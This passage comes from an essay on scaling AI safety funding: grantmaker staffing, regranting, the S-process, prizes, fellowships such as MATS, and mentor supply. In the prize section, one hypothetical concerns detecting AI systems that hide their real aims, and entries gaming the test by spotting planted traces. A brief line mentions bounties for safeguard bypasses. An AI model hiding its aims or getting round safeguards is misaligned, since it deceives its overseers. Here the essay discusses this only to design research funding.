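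All this slows growth. Hazell compared archived staff lists and found that Coefficient's programme staff grew to 2 to 2.5 times its size between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26–36% a year. He thinks Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. Each hiring round also takes months. Applications for the technical jobs closed on 24 November 2025, and Coefficient hoped to make offers in February. The new hires then had to leave their old jobs and learn their new ones.

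Several commenters asked why Coefficient doesn't accept slightly weaker candidates. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is valuable too. Whether such a hire is worthwhile depends on how good their grants are and how much of a manager's time they take. Suppose a weaker candidate would move $30 million a year into grants half as good as usual, and would take up a fifth of the time of a manager who moves $50 million a year. The field would gain the equivalent of $15 million of normal grants and lose $10 million, so the hire would be worth making. If the grants were only a quarter as good as usual, the gain would be $7.5 million, which is less than the loss.

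Coefficient can estimate these numbers better than its critics can. But the more money it says will go unspent without a hire, the stronger the case for lowering the hiring bar. Mendel expected his team to lower it slightly. He feared that going much further would do long-term harm, and acknowledged that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

### When one funder sets the limits

These staffing problems do more damage because most of the field's philanthropic money has come from one funder, Coefficient. If AI safety had a dozen funders of similar size, one could often cover for the gaps in another's expertise. When Coefficient's technical team had only three grantmakers, it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, in the words of its job advertisement. The researchers it passed over had few other places to go.

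What those few people know also affects which research gets money. One of Mendel's colleagues commented on his post that without him Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of how models work inside), because the colleague knew those areas much less well than Mendel did. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar importance. A critic who had spoken with Coefficient three times thought that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to judge work on the hardest parts of making AI safe, and that they mostly didn't fund it for that reason.

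If new donors all follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the same people will still choose which projects get funded. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million that year, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. Muehlhauser says Coefficient is advising dozens of other AI safety funders.

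Legal limits on the main donor can restrict the whole field, and they affect advocacy groups most. Good Ventures is a private foundation, and American law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, although they may give general support to charities that do some lobbying. Foundations and other charities may not support election campaigns at all. Coefficient can use some of its other partners to fund projects that involve lobbying, but these grants usually come with extra reporting. Individual donors can pay for lobbying or support a candidate directly if they are willing to give up the tax deduction.

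Good Ventures' preferences also affect which groups get grants. 80,000 Hours notes that Good Ventures has stopped funding some of the areas in which Coefficient made grants. Benjamin Todd wrote in early 2025 that these included many Republican-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the United States. A conservative group that wants to persuade Congress to regulate AI could therefore struggle to get money even if its plans are good.

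### Lighter investigations and faster decisions

Coefficient's staff can also handle more grants by investigating each one less. Buhl asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient should hire more grantmakers instead of doing this. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already asking for less rigour than a year before. He admitted that this wasn't a full answer, and he came close to conceding Buhl's point.

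Another invented example shows when Buhl's proposal would work. Suppose half of all proposals are good. A thorough investigation takes 60 hours and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, while a quick one takes 20 hours and is right 75% of the time. The table shows what a grantmaker could do in 1,200 hours.

| | Thorough investigations | Quick investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals investigated | 20 | 60 |
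| Good projects funded | 9 | 22.5 |
| Bad projects funded | 1 | 7.5 |

If bad projects only waste money, and money is plentiful, quick investigations are clearly better. But some bad projects do harm. If h is the harm done by a bad project divided by the benefit of a good one, quick investigations are better when 22.5 − 7.5h is greater than 9 − h, which is true when h is less than about 2.1. Thorough investigations are therefore better only if a bad project does more than about twice as much harm as a good project does good.

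Most research grants are probably well below that level, since a failed experiment mainly wastes money and a few people's time. Advocacy is riskier, and some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash. Buhl's proposal therefore makes most sense for research and renewals. It helps less with active grantmaking, where grantmakers spend much of their time designing projects and finding founders.

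Coefficient has faced this trade-off for about a decade. Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that longer investigations use up scarce staff time and delay grantees, and that a funder can check less once it trusts the investigator. By 2017 Coefficient had made this a rule. Senior staff had to be convinced by at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could make the last 10% with little more than basic checks.

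Coefficient Giving loosened its procedures further in 2026. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that investigations are now shorter and that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient has also cut steps that delayed grants clearly above its standard.

A funder's speed can decide whether a project happens. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and used a Coefficient grant to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

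The most striking case is a grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after first speaking with him, to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Under the standard process, the investigation alone usually takes one to three months. Hemmadi (2026) reports that Tsimerman will be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and that he has taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

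Coefficient did not need months to find out whether Tsimerman is a first-rate mathematician. It is harder to judge whether he can guide a new institute while working at OpenAI, and a longer investigation might have helped answer that question. Starting with $10 million limits the loss if the institute does badly. An unknown applicant with an equally good plan would probably have to wait longer, because the investigator would have much more to find out.

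Coefficient is also making larger grants, which move more money per hour of staff time because much of the legal and administrative work is similar whatever the grant's size. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous methods for aligning AI with what people intend. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building the field, slightly more than in all of 2025.

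The number of grantmakers therefore does not set a fixed limit on how much money a funder can commit. Coefficient still says that staff time is the main constraint on its impact, which is plausible because a few people can quickly promise large sums to teams they trust but need much longer to work out what else the field lacks and who could provide it. Large grants also shift some of the work to the grantees. Irving, for example, has $160 million to spend and now has to find enough people worth hiring.

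## Ways to give money with less staff time

Funders can move more money per hour of expert judgement by making large grants to trusted teams. They have also let more people make grants, used formulas to combine part-time evaluators' views, offered identical terms to whole batches of applicants, and paid only for finished results. As a rough benchmark for these methods, the hypothetical grantmaker in the previous section moved about $17,000 an hour by assessing new proposals and $75,000 an hour by renewing old grants.

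### Regranting

Regranting means giving individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. Manifund started a regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million for six months. It gave 14 regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each. A grant usually began with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient. The regrantor then published the reasons for the grant, and Manifund checked that it was legal and charitable before sending the money. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation.

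Regranting is fast because regrantors often already know the applicant and don't need to check references. But regrantors can overlook good people outside their circle, and they still have to find time for the work. A few weeks after Manifund gave its unpaid regrantors their budgets, it reported that they were making grants more slowly than it had expected.

The programme would also need to change a lot to handle the coming money. Each regrantor had an average of about $143,000 for half a year. At that rate, moving $1 billion a year would take about 3,500 regrantors, 2.5 times the number of people Abramovitch estimated work in AI safety (1,400). Larger budgets would reduce the number of regrantors needed, but a regrantor with $10 million soon runs out of acquaintances to fund and has to assess strangers, as an ordinary grantmaker does.

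### The S-process

The S-process, short for "simulation process", turns the opinions of several evaluators into a single set of grants without asking them to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) developed it with others for the donor Jaan Tallinn. It works as follows:

1. Organisations apply, and evaluators study the applications that interest them.
2. For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the project already has. The simplest curve needs two numbers, the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money is useless, with a straight line between them.
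3. The evaluators read each other's notes, argue and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each of them directs.
5. Software simulates the evaluators taking turns to give away small sums, such as $1,000. Each sum goes to the project that the evaluator currently values most, counting what other evaluators have already given it.

If the value of each additional dollar to a project falls in a straight line, the value of the next dollar is a(1 − x/c), where a is the value of the first dollar, x is the money the project has received so far and c is the amount at which more money becomes useless. In an invented example, a funder gives two evaluators $350,000 each.

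| Project | Evaluator A's a and c | Evaluator B's a and c | A's grants if alone | B's grants if alone | Grants together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, $500,000 | No value | $275,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Y | 6, $300,000 | 5, $250,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Z | No value | 9, $450,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $300,000 |

Evaluator A starts with project X, whose first dollar is worth 10. After $200,000, the next dollar to X is worth 6, the same as the first dollar to Y, so A begins to fund both. B does the same with Z and Y. If the two had worked separately, Y would have received $150,000. Together they give it $50,000 each, and the $50,000 they save goes to the projects that only one of them likes. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten would not change the grants.

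A project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, so unusual ideas have a better chance than they would in a committee. However, an evaluator who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it but can't block it, a weakness that matters most for advocacy.

The S-process can move a lot of money per hour of evaluator time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators recommended $34.3 million in grants. That is about $95,000 an hour if each evaluator spent the 30 hours that SFF asks for, or $29,000 an hour at a more realistic 100 hours each. Even the lower figure is above the $17,000 benchmark for new proposals, but many of the recipients, such as METR and MATS, were already well known, and both figures leave out the time of the staff who run the process.

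The 2026 round put more strain on the evaluators. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of them complained that SFF had asked them to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. This evaluator did not read any application in full and said that decisions take five months from the deadline. The head of the company that runs SFF replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications. He added that SFF also has a faster route, speculation grants, which trusted individuals can approve before the main round. They had approved over $8 million of these in April and May.

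The curves can also be wrong. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until a colleague objected and the evaluator raised some of the limits. A participant, who may have been that evaluator, said the figures made more sense in context. Such mistakes matter beyond a single round because the curves are the closest thing the field has to a measurement of its absorptive capacity. If SFF published the combined curves, outsiders could see roughly how much money its applicants could use before the next dollar fell below a given standard.

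Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, opens the S-process to more donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation pays for most of Coefficient's grants. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, which addresses the common problem of each donor waiting for someone else to pay first.

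The platform saves donors a lot of time. Habryka estimates that a donor needs two or three hours if they bring their own evaluator, about ten to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 to pick grants directly. But some of the work shifts to evaluators, who need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each quarter. Many of them have other important jobs in the field. The first group included the chief strategy officer of Epoch AI and the head of the Long-Term Future Fund.

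Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%. Together, these fees come to $1 million on a $20 million round, which is cheap if the choices are good. But an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether they make one large grant or fifty small ones, which take far longer to assess. The fee therefore favours large grants, even though Habryka himself says many of the most effective ones are small.

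The first round was meant to take two months from the application deadline to the recommendations, with money usually following within another month. That is about as long as Coefficient's standard process takes for an American nonprofit. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average decision to two or three weeks. Individuals with their own budgets can already pay immediately. If a round later supports a project they have funded, the first dollars of that support refill their budget. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says the first round's grants are now decided, but it is too early to know what work they will produce.

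### Standard terms in batches

Y Combinator, which invests in new companies, saves time by offering every company it accepts $500,000 on the same terms. It takes 250 to 300 companies per batch from tens of thousands of applications, so it can commit $125 million to $150 million per batch without negotiating each investment. Its partners rely on short, structured interviews and can decide within weeks.

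Charitable funders can copy much of this. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes awards of $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, three months after the Foundation launched the fund. The grants were unrestricted and averaged about $195,000. They would account for almost all of the Foundation's giving that year. However, they went to existing organisations and did not pay for AI safety work.

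Safety funders that review applications in batches still need experts to choose among them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and announced its first 60 grantees, with £27 million available in total. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), about the grants programme run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports 654 applications and 42 grants. Some good ideas went unfunded because the evaluators couldn't examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable.

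Batches can also waste applicants' time. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of a one-year fellowship whose 300 applicants each spend a day applying, which might use more research time than the fellowship pays for. He also mocks the Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which gives eight research teams $250,000 and six months to compete for a $10 million grant, as science run like a start-up accelerator. The competition could still be worthwhile if the losing teams also produce useful work in those six months, but safety researchers who spend them preparing for a demonstration day may learn more about pleasing judges than about their research problem.

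Y Combinator can also profit from a few enormously valuable companies even if hundreds of others fail, and it soon learns from customers and later investors which ones are growing. Safety funders lack both advantages. A safety organisation can hire quickly, publish often and attract donors without making AI any safer. A funder could still use standard terms for small first grants, perhaps $100,000 for six months of research, and investigate carefully only the teams that ask for more. The money would arrive quickly, but a new team would still need months to recruit and learn before producing much.

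### Paying for results

With pull funding, a funder names a result and pays whoever achieves it. The funder doesn't have to decide in advance which team is best, and it pays nothing if everyone fails. Three well-known schemes offered very different amounts:

| Scheme | Offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari XPRIZE | $10 million, announced in 1996, for a private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks | SpaceShipOne won in 2004 |
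| DARPA Grand Challenge | $1 million in 2004, then $2 million in 2005, for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course | Nobody finished in 2004; five vehicles finished in 2005, and Stanford's won |
| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment | $1.5 billion, pledged in 2007 by five governments and the Gates Foundation | Three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one by 2020 |

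The vaccine scheme was a purchase commitment rather than a prize. Donors promised to top up the price of early doses for poor countries if a vaccine met preset safety and effectiveness standards. In return, manufacturers supplied later doses at a low price. A pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, so the scheme paid companies more for developing and supplying suitable versions at scale than for making a scientific breakthrough.

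Supporters of prizes like how much of other people's money they attract. The 26 teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize spent more than $100 million. This is very useful to a sponsor who is short of money, but AI safety may soon have plenty of money and too few researchers, and 26 teams working on the same prize would occupy many of them. Teams also have to cover their own costs until they win, which shuts out independent researchers unless they get a grant first.

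A larger difficulty, and most of the work, is defining the result to be paid for. This is easier when anyone can see the result, such as a spacecraft reaching a required height or a car crossing a desert. One entry in Manifund's 2026 essay contest on how to handle the new money proposed an AI safety prize of at least $100 million, but specified only that the target should be hard to achieve and easy to recognise.

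Suppose a sponsor offers $10 million for a method that detects whether an AI system is hiding its real aims. To judge the entries, the sponsor needs systems whose hidden aims it already knows, so it has to plant those aims during training. A team could then win the prize with a method that detects traces of the planting but misses hidden aims that arise in ordinary training.

Narrower results are easier to specify. A funder could pay for an independent reproduction of a paper's main finding, a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or the discovery of a flaw that lets users get round a model's safeguards. The same contest entry suggested rolling bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for such work, which would suit people whom grantmakers don't know. Checking a proof by computer takes very little expert time. Reproductions take more, because a judge has to decide whether a failed attempt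 reflects a false finding or a careless experiment.

Purchase commitments could support safety products that companies would buy at the right price, such as outside audits or secure computing. Climate funders tried something similar in 2022, when Ransohoff, who made the $37 billion estimate, launched Frontier with a commitment to buy $925 million of permanent carbon removal by 2030. But a specification for auditing today's models could be out of date before any supplier meets it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same every year.

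If timelines are two or three years, most large prizes would be too slow. The Ansari contest took eight years, and XPRIZE's $100 million carbon removal contest took four. The Grand Challenge is more encouraging, since the second race took place about a year and a half after the first failed, but many of the teams had already built vehicles. Small bounties could produce results within months, and perhaps faster if AI systems do much of the work. They would also attract many worthless AI-written entries, so a sponsor should limit them to results it can check with little staff time.

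### Designing a project before finding someone to run it

In a normal grant application, one person has to notice a problem, design a project and prove that they can run it. Somebody who can do only one of these usually fails. Two organisations have begun to split up these tasks.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, runs a call for project ideas called the Launch Sequence. People can propose a project that would help prepare the world for advanced AI without offering to lead it. The institute helps develop promising ideas into plans, publishes them, introduces them to funders and helps find a leader. It pays $10,000 for a published proposal and $1,000 for a published idea. Atlas Computing, led by Evan Miyazono, wants to employ full-time "field strategists" to find neglected problems and plan projects around them.

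A funder saves time mainly because it only has to judge whether each applicant can carry out a particular plan. If outside designers and recruiters did half the work of starting a new organisation, the previous section's hypothetical grantmaker could start eight a year instead of four and move $16 million instead of $8 million. Eight published plans at $10,000 each would cost $80,000, plus the institute's own staff time.

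Funders can also publish their own plans. In its call on middle powers, Astralis Foundation lists the projects it wants and invites people to propose how they would carry them out. This gives applicants a better idea of what the funder wants, but the funder may find it hard to tell applicants who understand the list from those who simply repeat it.

Miyazono argues that planning a project and running it take largely different skills. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, which announced the winners of Manifund's contest, praised his essay but doubted whether one person can hand a strategy to another. Founders often change their plans after talking to users or running the first experiment, and someone who didn't design the plan may not know which parts matter. This is less of a concern for public projects with a clear purpose, such as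 building a standard test for AI systems, than for a research group whose questions will change every month.

The sensible compromise is to let the new leader rewrite the plan and keep the designer on as a paid adviser for the first few months. Even then, separating the designer's job from the leader's saves time mostly before the grant is made.

### When the talent and ideas are missing

These methods would achieve little if there were too few good people and projects to fund. One response to the expected windfall argues that even a thousand times as many grantmakers could not use the money well, because the field lacks the talent and ideas. If so, faster grantmaking would send more money to the same organisations.

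Favaloro found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start, and the Cooperative AI Foundation couldn't fill half its budget. But experienced evaluators see projects they would fund with more money. Zvi, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the opportunities in 2026 were much better than before and that he would gladly have given his choices far more than the round could provide. In 2021, by contrast, he had thought that any one evaluator given the whole $9.6 million would have returned a good part of it.

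Zvi also said that the process was "clearly breaking down" under more than 200 applications. So in 2026 the field seems to have had more good projects than its evaluators could handle, at least at SFF's scale of tens of millions of dollars a year, though that doesn't mean it has enough for billions. Lightcone Commons will let evaluators ignore subjects they don't know and give them AI tools and first ratings from its staff. These changes should help evaluators find more of the existing good projects but won't create new ones.

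The critic proposes spending part of the money on shared equipment that anyone can borrow. A funder might buy computing power or specialised AI models and let researchers book time on them. Committees would choose tools instead of projects, and one good purchase could serve thousands of people, including some that no grantmaker would have found.

Versions of this already exist. Thinking Machines Lab offers credits to safety researchers, and Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* provides office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin, with or without a grant. Both organisations still choose among applicants, and an open library would have to do the same once demand exceeded supply. It would also have to stop people from booking computing time for unrelated or dangerous work.

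Grants of computing power make most sense for capable people who lack only equipment. A programmer with a good idea and no computing budget could start within days, and the results would give the field a cheap way to find people worth funding. The grants do much less to relieve the shortage of ideas. A funder could spend $100 million on processors in a single order, but beginners would still need an experienced researcher to tell them which experiments were worth running.

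## Researchers and the people who train them

Stephen McAleese counted about 400 people working full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. There were a few dozen in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. If these figures are roughly right, more than half of the people in the field in 2025 had joined within the previous three years and needed someone to train them.

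### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese made both counts by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each worked full-time on safety. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, but his final figure for each organisation was an intuitive guess. The 2025 list has about 70 technical organisations and 45 others, such as policy institutes and campaign groups. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he puts the 2025 result at 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) also estimated about 400 for the start of 2023.

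An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, but part of it comes from a longer list of organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, for example, existed in 2022 but appear only in the later count. The figures for technical research are easier to compare, and they doubled over the same period, which is 26% a year. McAleese's own curve for technical staff gives 21%, but it is drawn as if every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened, which exaggerates the early numbers and makes growth look slower.

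Both counts probably miss many people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that his list covered only staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that a lot of technical safety work happens elsewhere. The list also included 10 people at the researcher's own centre, but the researcher's estimate was 18. McAleese agreed with the general point.

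The gap at AI companies looks larger. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimated that four companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, around 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's list has 25 people at OpenAI. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because "safety" at a company can include protecting users from fraud or distress as well as preventing catastrophes.

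University researchers are hard to count because many spend only part of their time on safety. Two leading machine learning conferences accepted about 1,000 AI safety papers in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify titles and abstracts. Of the 954 papers the counters could retrieve in full, only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of whom worked in academia. They recruited mainly through one conference, so the true share could be quite different.

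Nobody seems to have published a careful count of the whole field for 2026. Abramovitch's figure of 1,400 only extends an earlier estimate. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a guess of "a few thousand people", which is plausible if it includes academics and company staff. But the lower figures may be more useful to a funder who wants to expand independent safety work, since people at OpenAI already have a well-funded employer.

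### Which people are missing

Young researchers are the easiest to find. Most enter the field through fellowships, which fund newcomers to do supervised research, often for a few months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the number McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025.

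If 80% of these fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year and more than double in size. It has not grown nearly that fast in recent years, so some people probably complete more than one fellowship, and many others must be leaving the field afterwards. According to the review, the 80% retention reported by the best-known programmes is unlikely to hold for short or remote ones.

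Senior researchers, who can run a project and supervise others, are much scarcer. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and, according to the review, concluded that organisations have so few seniors that they are extremely selective about juniors and can only take those who need little supervision. Recent progress in AI also seems to be shifting demand towards experienced people, perhaps because models can do more of a junior's coding and analysis but organisations still need someone to decide what to study. Even people already working in the field tend to be fairly new to it. The researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey had worked on AI safety or ethics for an average of 4.4 years.

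Research managers are especially hard to find, although they don't have to be great researchers. Their job is to keep projects moving and coach the people working on them. The review suggests that AI safety lacks leaders in general partly because its researchers often get as much pay and status as managers, without the responsibility of running anything. In most companies, managers get more of both, so people compete to become one.

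Policy groups want people who understand both AI and government, as well as experienced political operators. Some jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and others require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, so a group may have very few possible candidates. The review found only 15 to 20 fellowships for policy work, which train perhaps several hundred people a year. Public evidence on hiring in this area is thin and mostly old, according to the review.

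New laws could suddenly increase the need for people who can test AI systems and question the companies that make them. A bill in Massachusetts would require annual audits of AI companies and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system, and that training more could take longer than many people realise.

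Security specialists protect models from theft and sabotage. AI companies asked for information security skills in nearly half of their listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, but very few safety programmes teach these skills. The review leaves open how long this shortage will last, because AI models have become so good at hacking that they may change what human specialists do.

The review's author had been in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on posts by staff at MATS and Coefficient. But evidence from an employer supports the review. The testing organisation METR had 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but couldn't find the people. Pay was not an obvious obstacle, since METR was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*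 (2026), a Chinese report of the interview.

### What a mentor does

A mentor helps a newcomer choose a question worth studying, knows which experiments others have already tried, and looks for mistakes in the results. At MATS, fellows develop a project with one or more mentors over 10 to 12 weeks and become more independent as they go. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, promising fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research with continued mentoring, and about 80% of applicants are accepted.

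Mentoring takes up the time of people who are already busy. If each trainee needs four hours of a mentor's week, one for a meeting and three for reading drafts, checking code and answering questions, then two trainees take a fifth of a 40-hour week and ten would take all of it. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and UK AISI, so each trainee takes up some of a senior researcher's time at one of these organisations.

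A funder can free up a mentor's time by paying someone else to do the parts of the job that don't require a leading researcher. According to *Applying to MATS*, research managers hold regular check-ins, help with stalled projects, comment on research plans and assist with job applications. If a research manager took over two of the four weekly hours, the mentor could take on twice as many trainees in the same time, but would still have to judge whether each project was worth doing.

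### How MATS grew

MATS began with a $250,000 grant and a first cohort of five. By the summer of 2026, it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. That autumn it moved from two cohorts a year to three, which at that size would train about 360 people a year. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports only 527 alumni since the programme began.

Training fellows costs little compared with the money that may be coming. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing, plus housing and food. Stipends and computing for 120 fellows come to $5.2 million. Ten programmes of this size, each with three cohorts a year, would spend about $156 million a year on these two items. Finding 1,000 mentors for them would be harder, because that is almost as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

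Most MATS alumni seem to stay in the field. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. A newer figure, covering everyone who finished before 2026, is 75%, but the drop may only mean that some of the most recent alumni are still looking for work. MATS also says that 10% of alumni have co-founded start-ups in the area.

These are good results, but they don't show how much of the success is due to MATS. People who are still in the field have more reason to answer an alumni survey than people who have left, and MATS warns that its 2025 survey of 123 alumni leaned heavily towards the engaged and successful. Longterm Wiki summarises an earlier survey in which 78% of 72 respondents worked on alignment, with a response rate of 46%. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them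 did.

MATS also chooses people who are already able and interested, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* notes that differences in later results partly reflect who applied. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show what the training adds.

### Why programmes turn good people away

Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A programme with 120 places and a 3% acceptance rate has 4,000 applicants. If just a tenth of them could become good researchers, a programme that selected perfectly would still have to reject 280 of those 400.

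Fellowships will make mistakes when choosing applicants, because nobody has time to read 4,000 applications carefully. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person about four months of full-time work. Even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. The people who run fellowships are also wary of letting AI screen applications, except perhaps to reject obvious mismatches.

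Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions this but doesn't fully explain it. One likely reason is that leaving a place empty does little harm, while a weak fellow uses up hours of a mentor's time. Programmes that can't tell which of two similar applicants is the weak one may reject both.

Programmes can lose fewer good people without spending much more. The review suggests that they share promising applications, invite applicants who narrowly missed a place at another programme straight to interview, and tell people when they met the standard but there wasn't a place for them. MATS made a related change in summer 2026, when it began to review applications centrally instead of having each research stream review its own. A central team should more easily notice when a strong applicant's preferred mentor is full and pass the applicant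 to another mentor. These changes would make better use of existing mentors but wouldn't increase their number.

### How fast the supply of mentors can grow

Suppose the field has 100 mentors, and each takes two trainees a year. Of the 200 trainees, 160 (80%) stay in AI safety, and 16 of those (10%) become mentors three years after they started. These numbers are invented, but a gain of 160 people a year is not far from McAleese's counts, in which technical research gained about 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025.

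In this example, the number of mentors doesn't change for three years and then grows by 16 a year. The table compares this with other possibilities. "Researchers gained" means trainees who stayed in the field.

| | Mentors in year 3 | Mentors in year 5 | Researchers gained by end of year 3 | Researchers gained by end of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trainees per mentor | 100 | 132 | 480 | 877 |
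| Four trainees per mentor, equally well trained | 100 | 164 | 960 | 1,907 |
| Four trainees per mentor, but only 60% stay and 5% of those become mentors | 100 | 124 | 720 | 1,286 |
| Two trainees per mentor, plus 25 experienced outsiders a year who start mentoring after one year | 150 | 236 | 600 | 1,283 |

If transformative AI arrives within three years, nobody who starts training now will become a mentor in time. Giving each mentor more trainees helps much sooner. Even if the training gets noticeably worse, as in the third row, the field has 50% more new researchers by the end of year 3. Later, though, the field will have fewer mentors than it would have had with smaller groups. A funder who expects transformative AI in two or three years should therefore accept more crowded training than one who expects it in fifteen.

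The third row may still be too optimistic, because it is based only on how many people stay, not on how good their work is. A researcher who never learned to tell an important result from a fluke could take up other people's time for years.

Recruiting outsiders is the only option in the table that adds mentors before year 4. The 25 people a year would also do their own research, which the table leaves out. But they would have to be good, and willing to supervise others in a subject they had just learned.

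The field also has to keep its existing mentors. If a tenth of the original 100 left each year, only 73 would remain after three years, and the first 16 home-grown mentors would bring the total only to 89. A grant that keeps a senior researcher in the field could therefore be worth more than several fellowships.

### Paying more

Money could shorten some of these delays by attracting people who already have the skills, but AI companies want the same people. A nonprofit may be able to match a company's salary, but it has no shares to offer. Based on Ransohoff's estimate and the offering price, Anthropic's staff have set aside about $74 billion for charity alone, an average of $14 million each. That average is misleading because early employees probably hold most of the money and some belongs to people who have left, but it gives a rough idea of the equity nonprofits have to compete with.

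Higher salaries also cost more than they first appear to. Suppose an organisation with 35 staff offers $100,000 a year more to attract five new people. If it gives its existing staff the same raise to be fair to them, that costs $3.5 million a year, or $700,000 for each new person on top of their own salary. A funder with billions to spend might reasonably accept this, but only if the new staff do work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

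How much a new hire adds to the field therefore depends on where they come from. When one safety group hires from another, the field gains only the difference in value between the person's new work and their old work. In an online discussion of METR's hiring, a commenter recognised about half of its staff as people who had already been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought many of them would otherwise be working on a similar project. METR's side maintained that it tried not to pull people away from other good work and had not greatly reduced the supply of technical researchers.

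Hiring someone from a company's product team or keeping a professor at a university is a clearer gain. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. A professor who leaves also stops training students, so the loss extends beyond one researcher.

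Pay probably matters most for people who have no strong attachment to the field and would have to take a large pay cut to join it, such as experienced security engineers. It seems to matter less for research jobs at METR, where a salary of half a million dollars hasn't attracted enough candidates. Offering a million might bring in some applicants from AI companies, but METR would still have to find people who meet its standard among the few who have done similar work.

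### Recruiting experienced people from other fields

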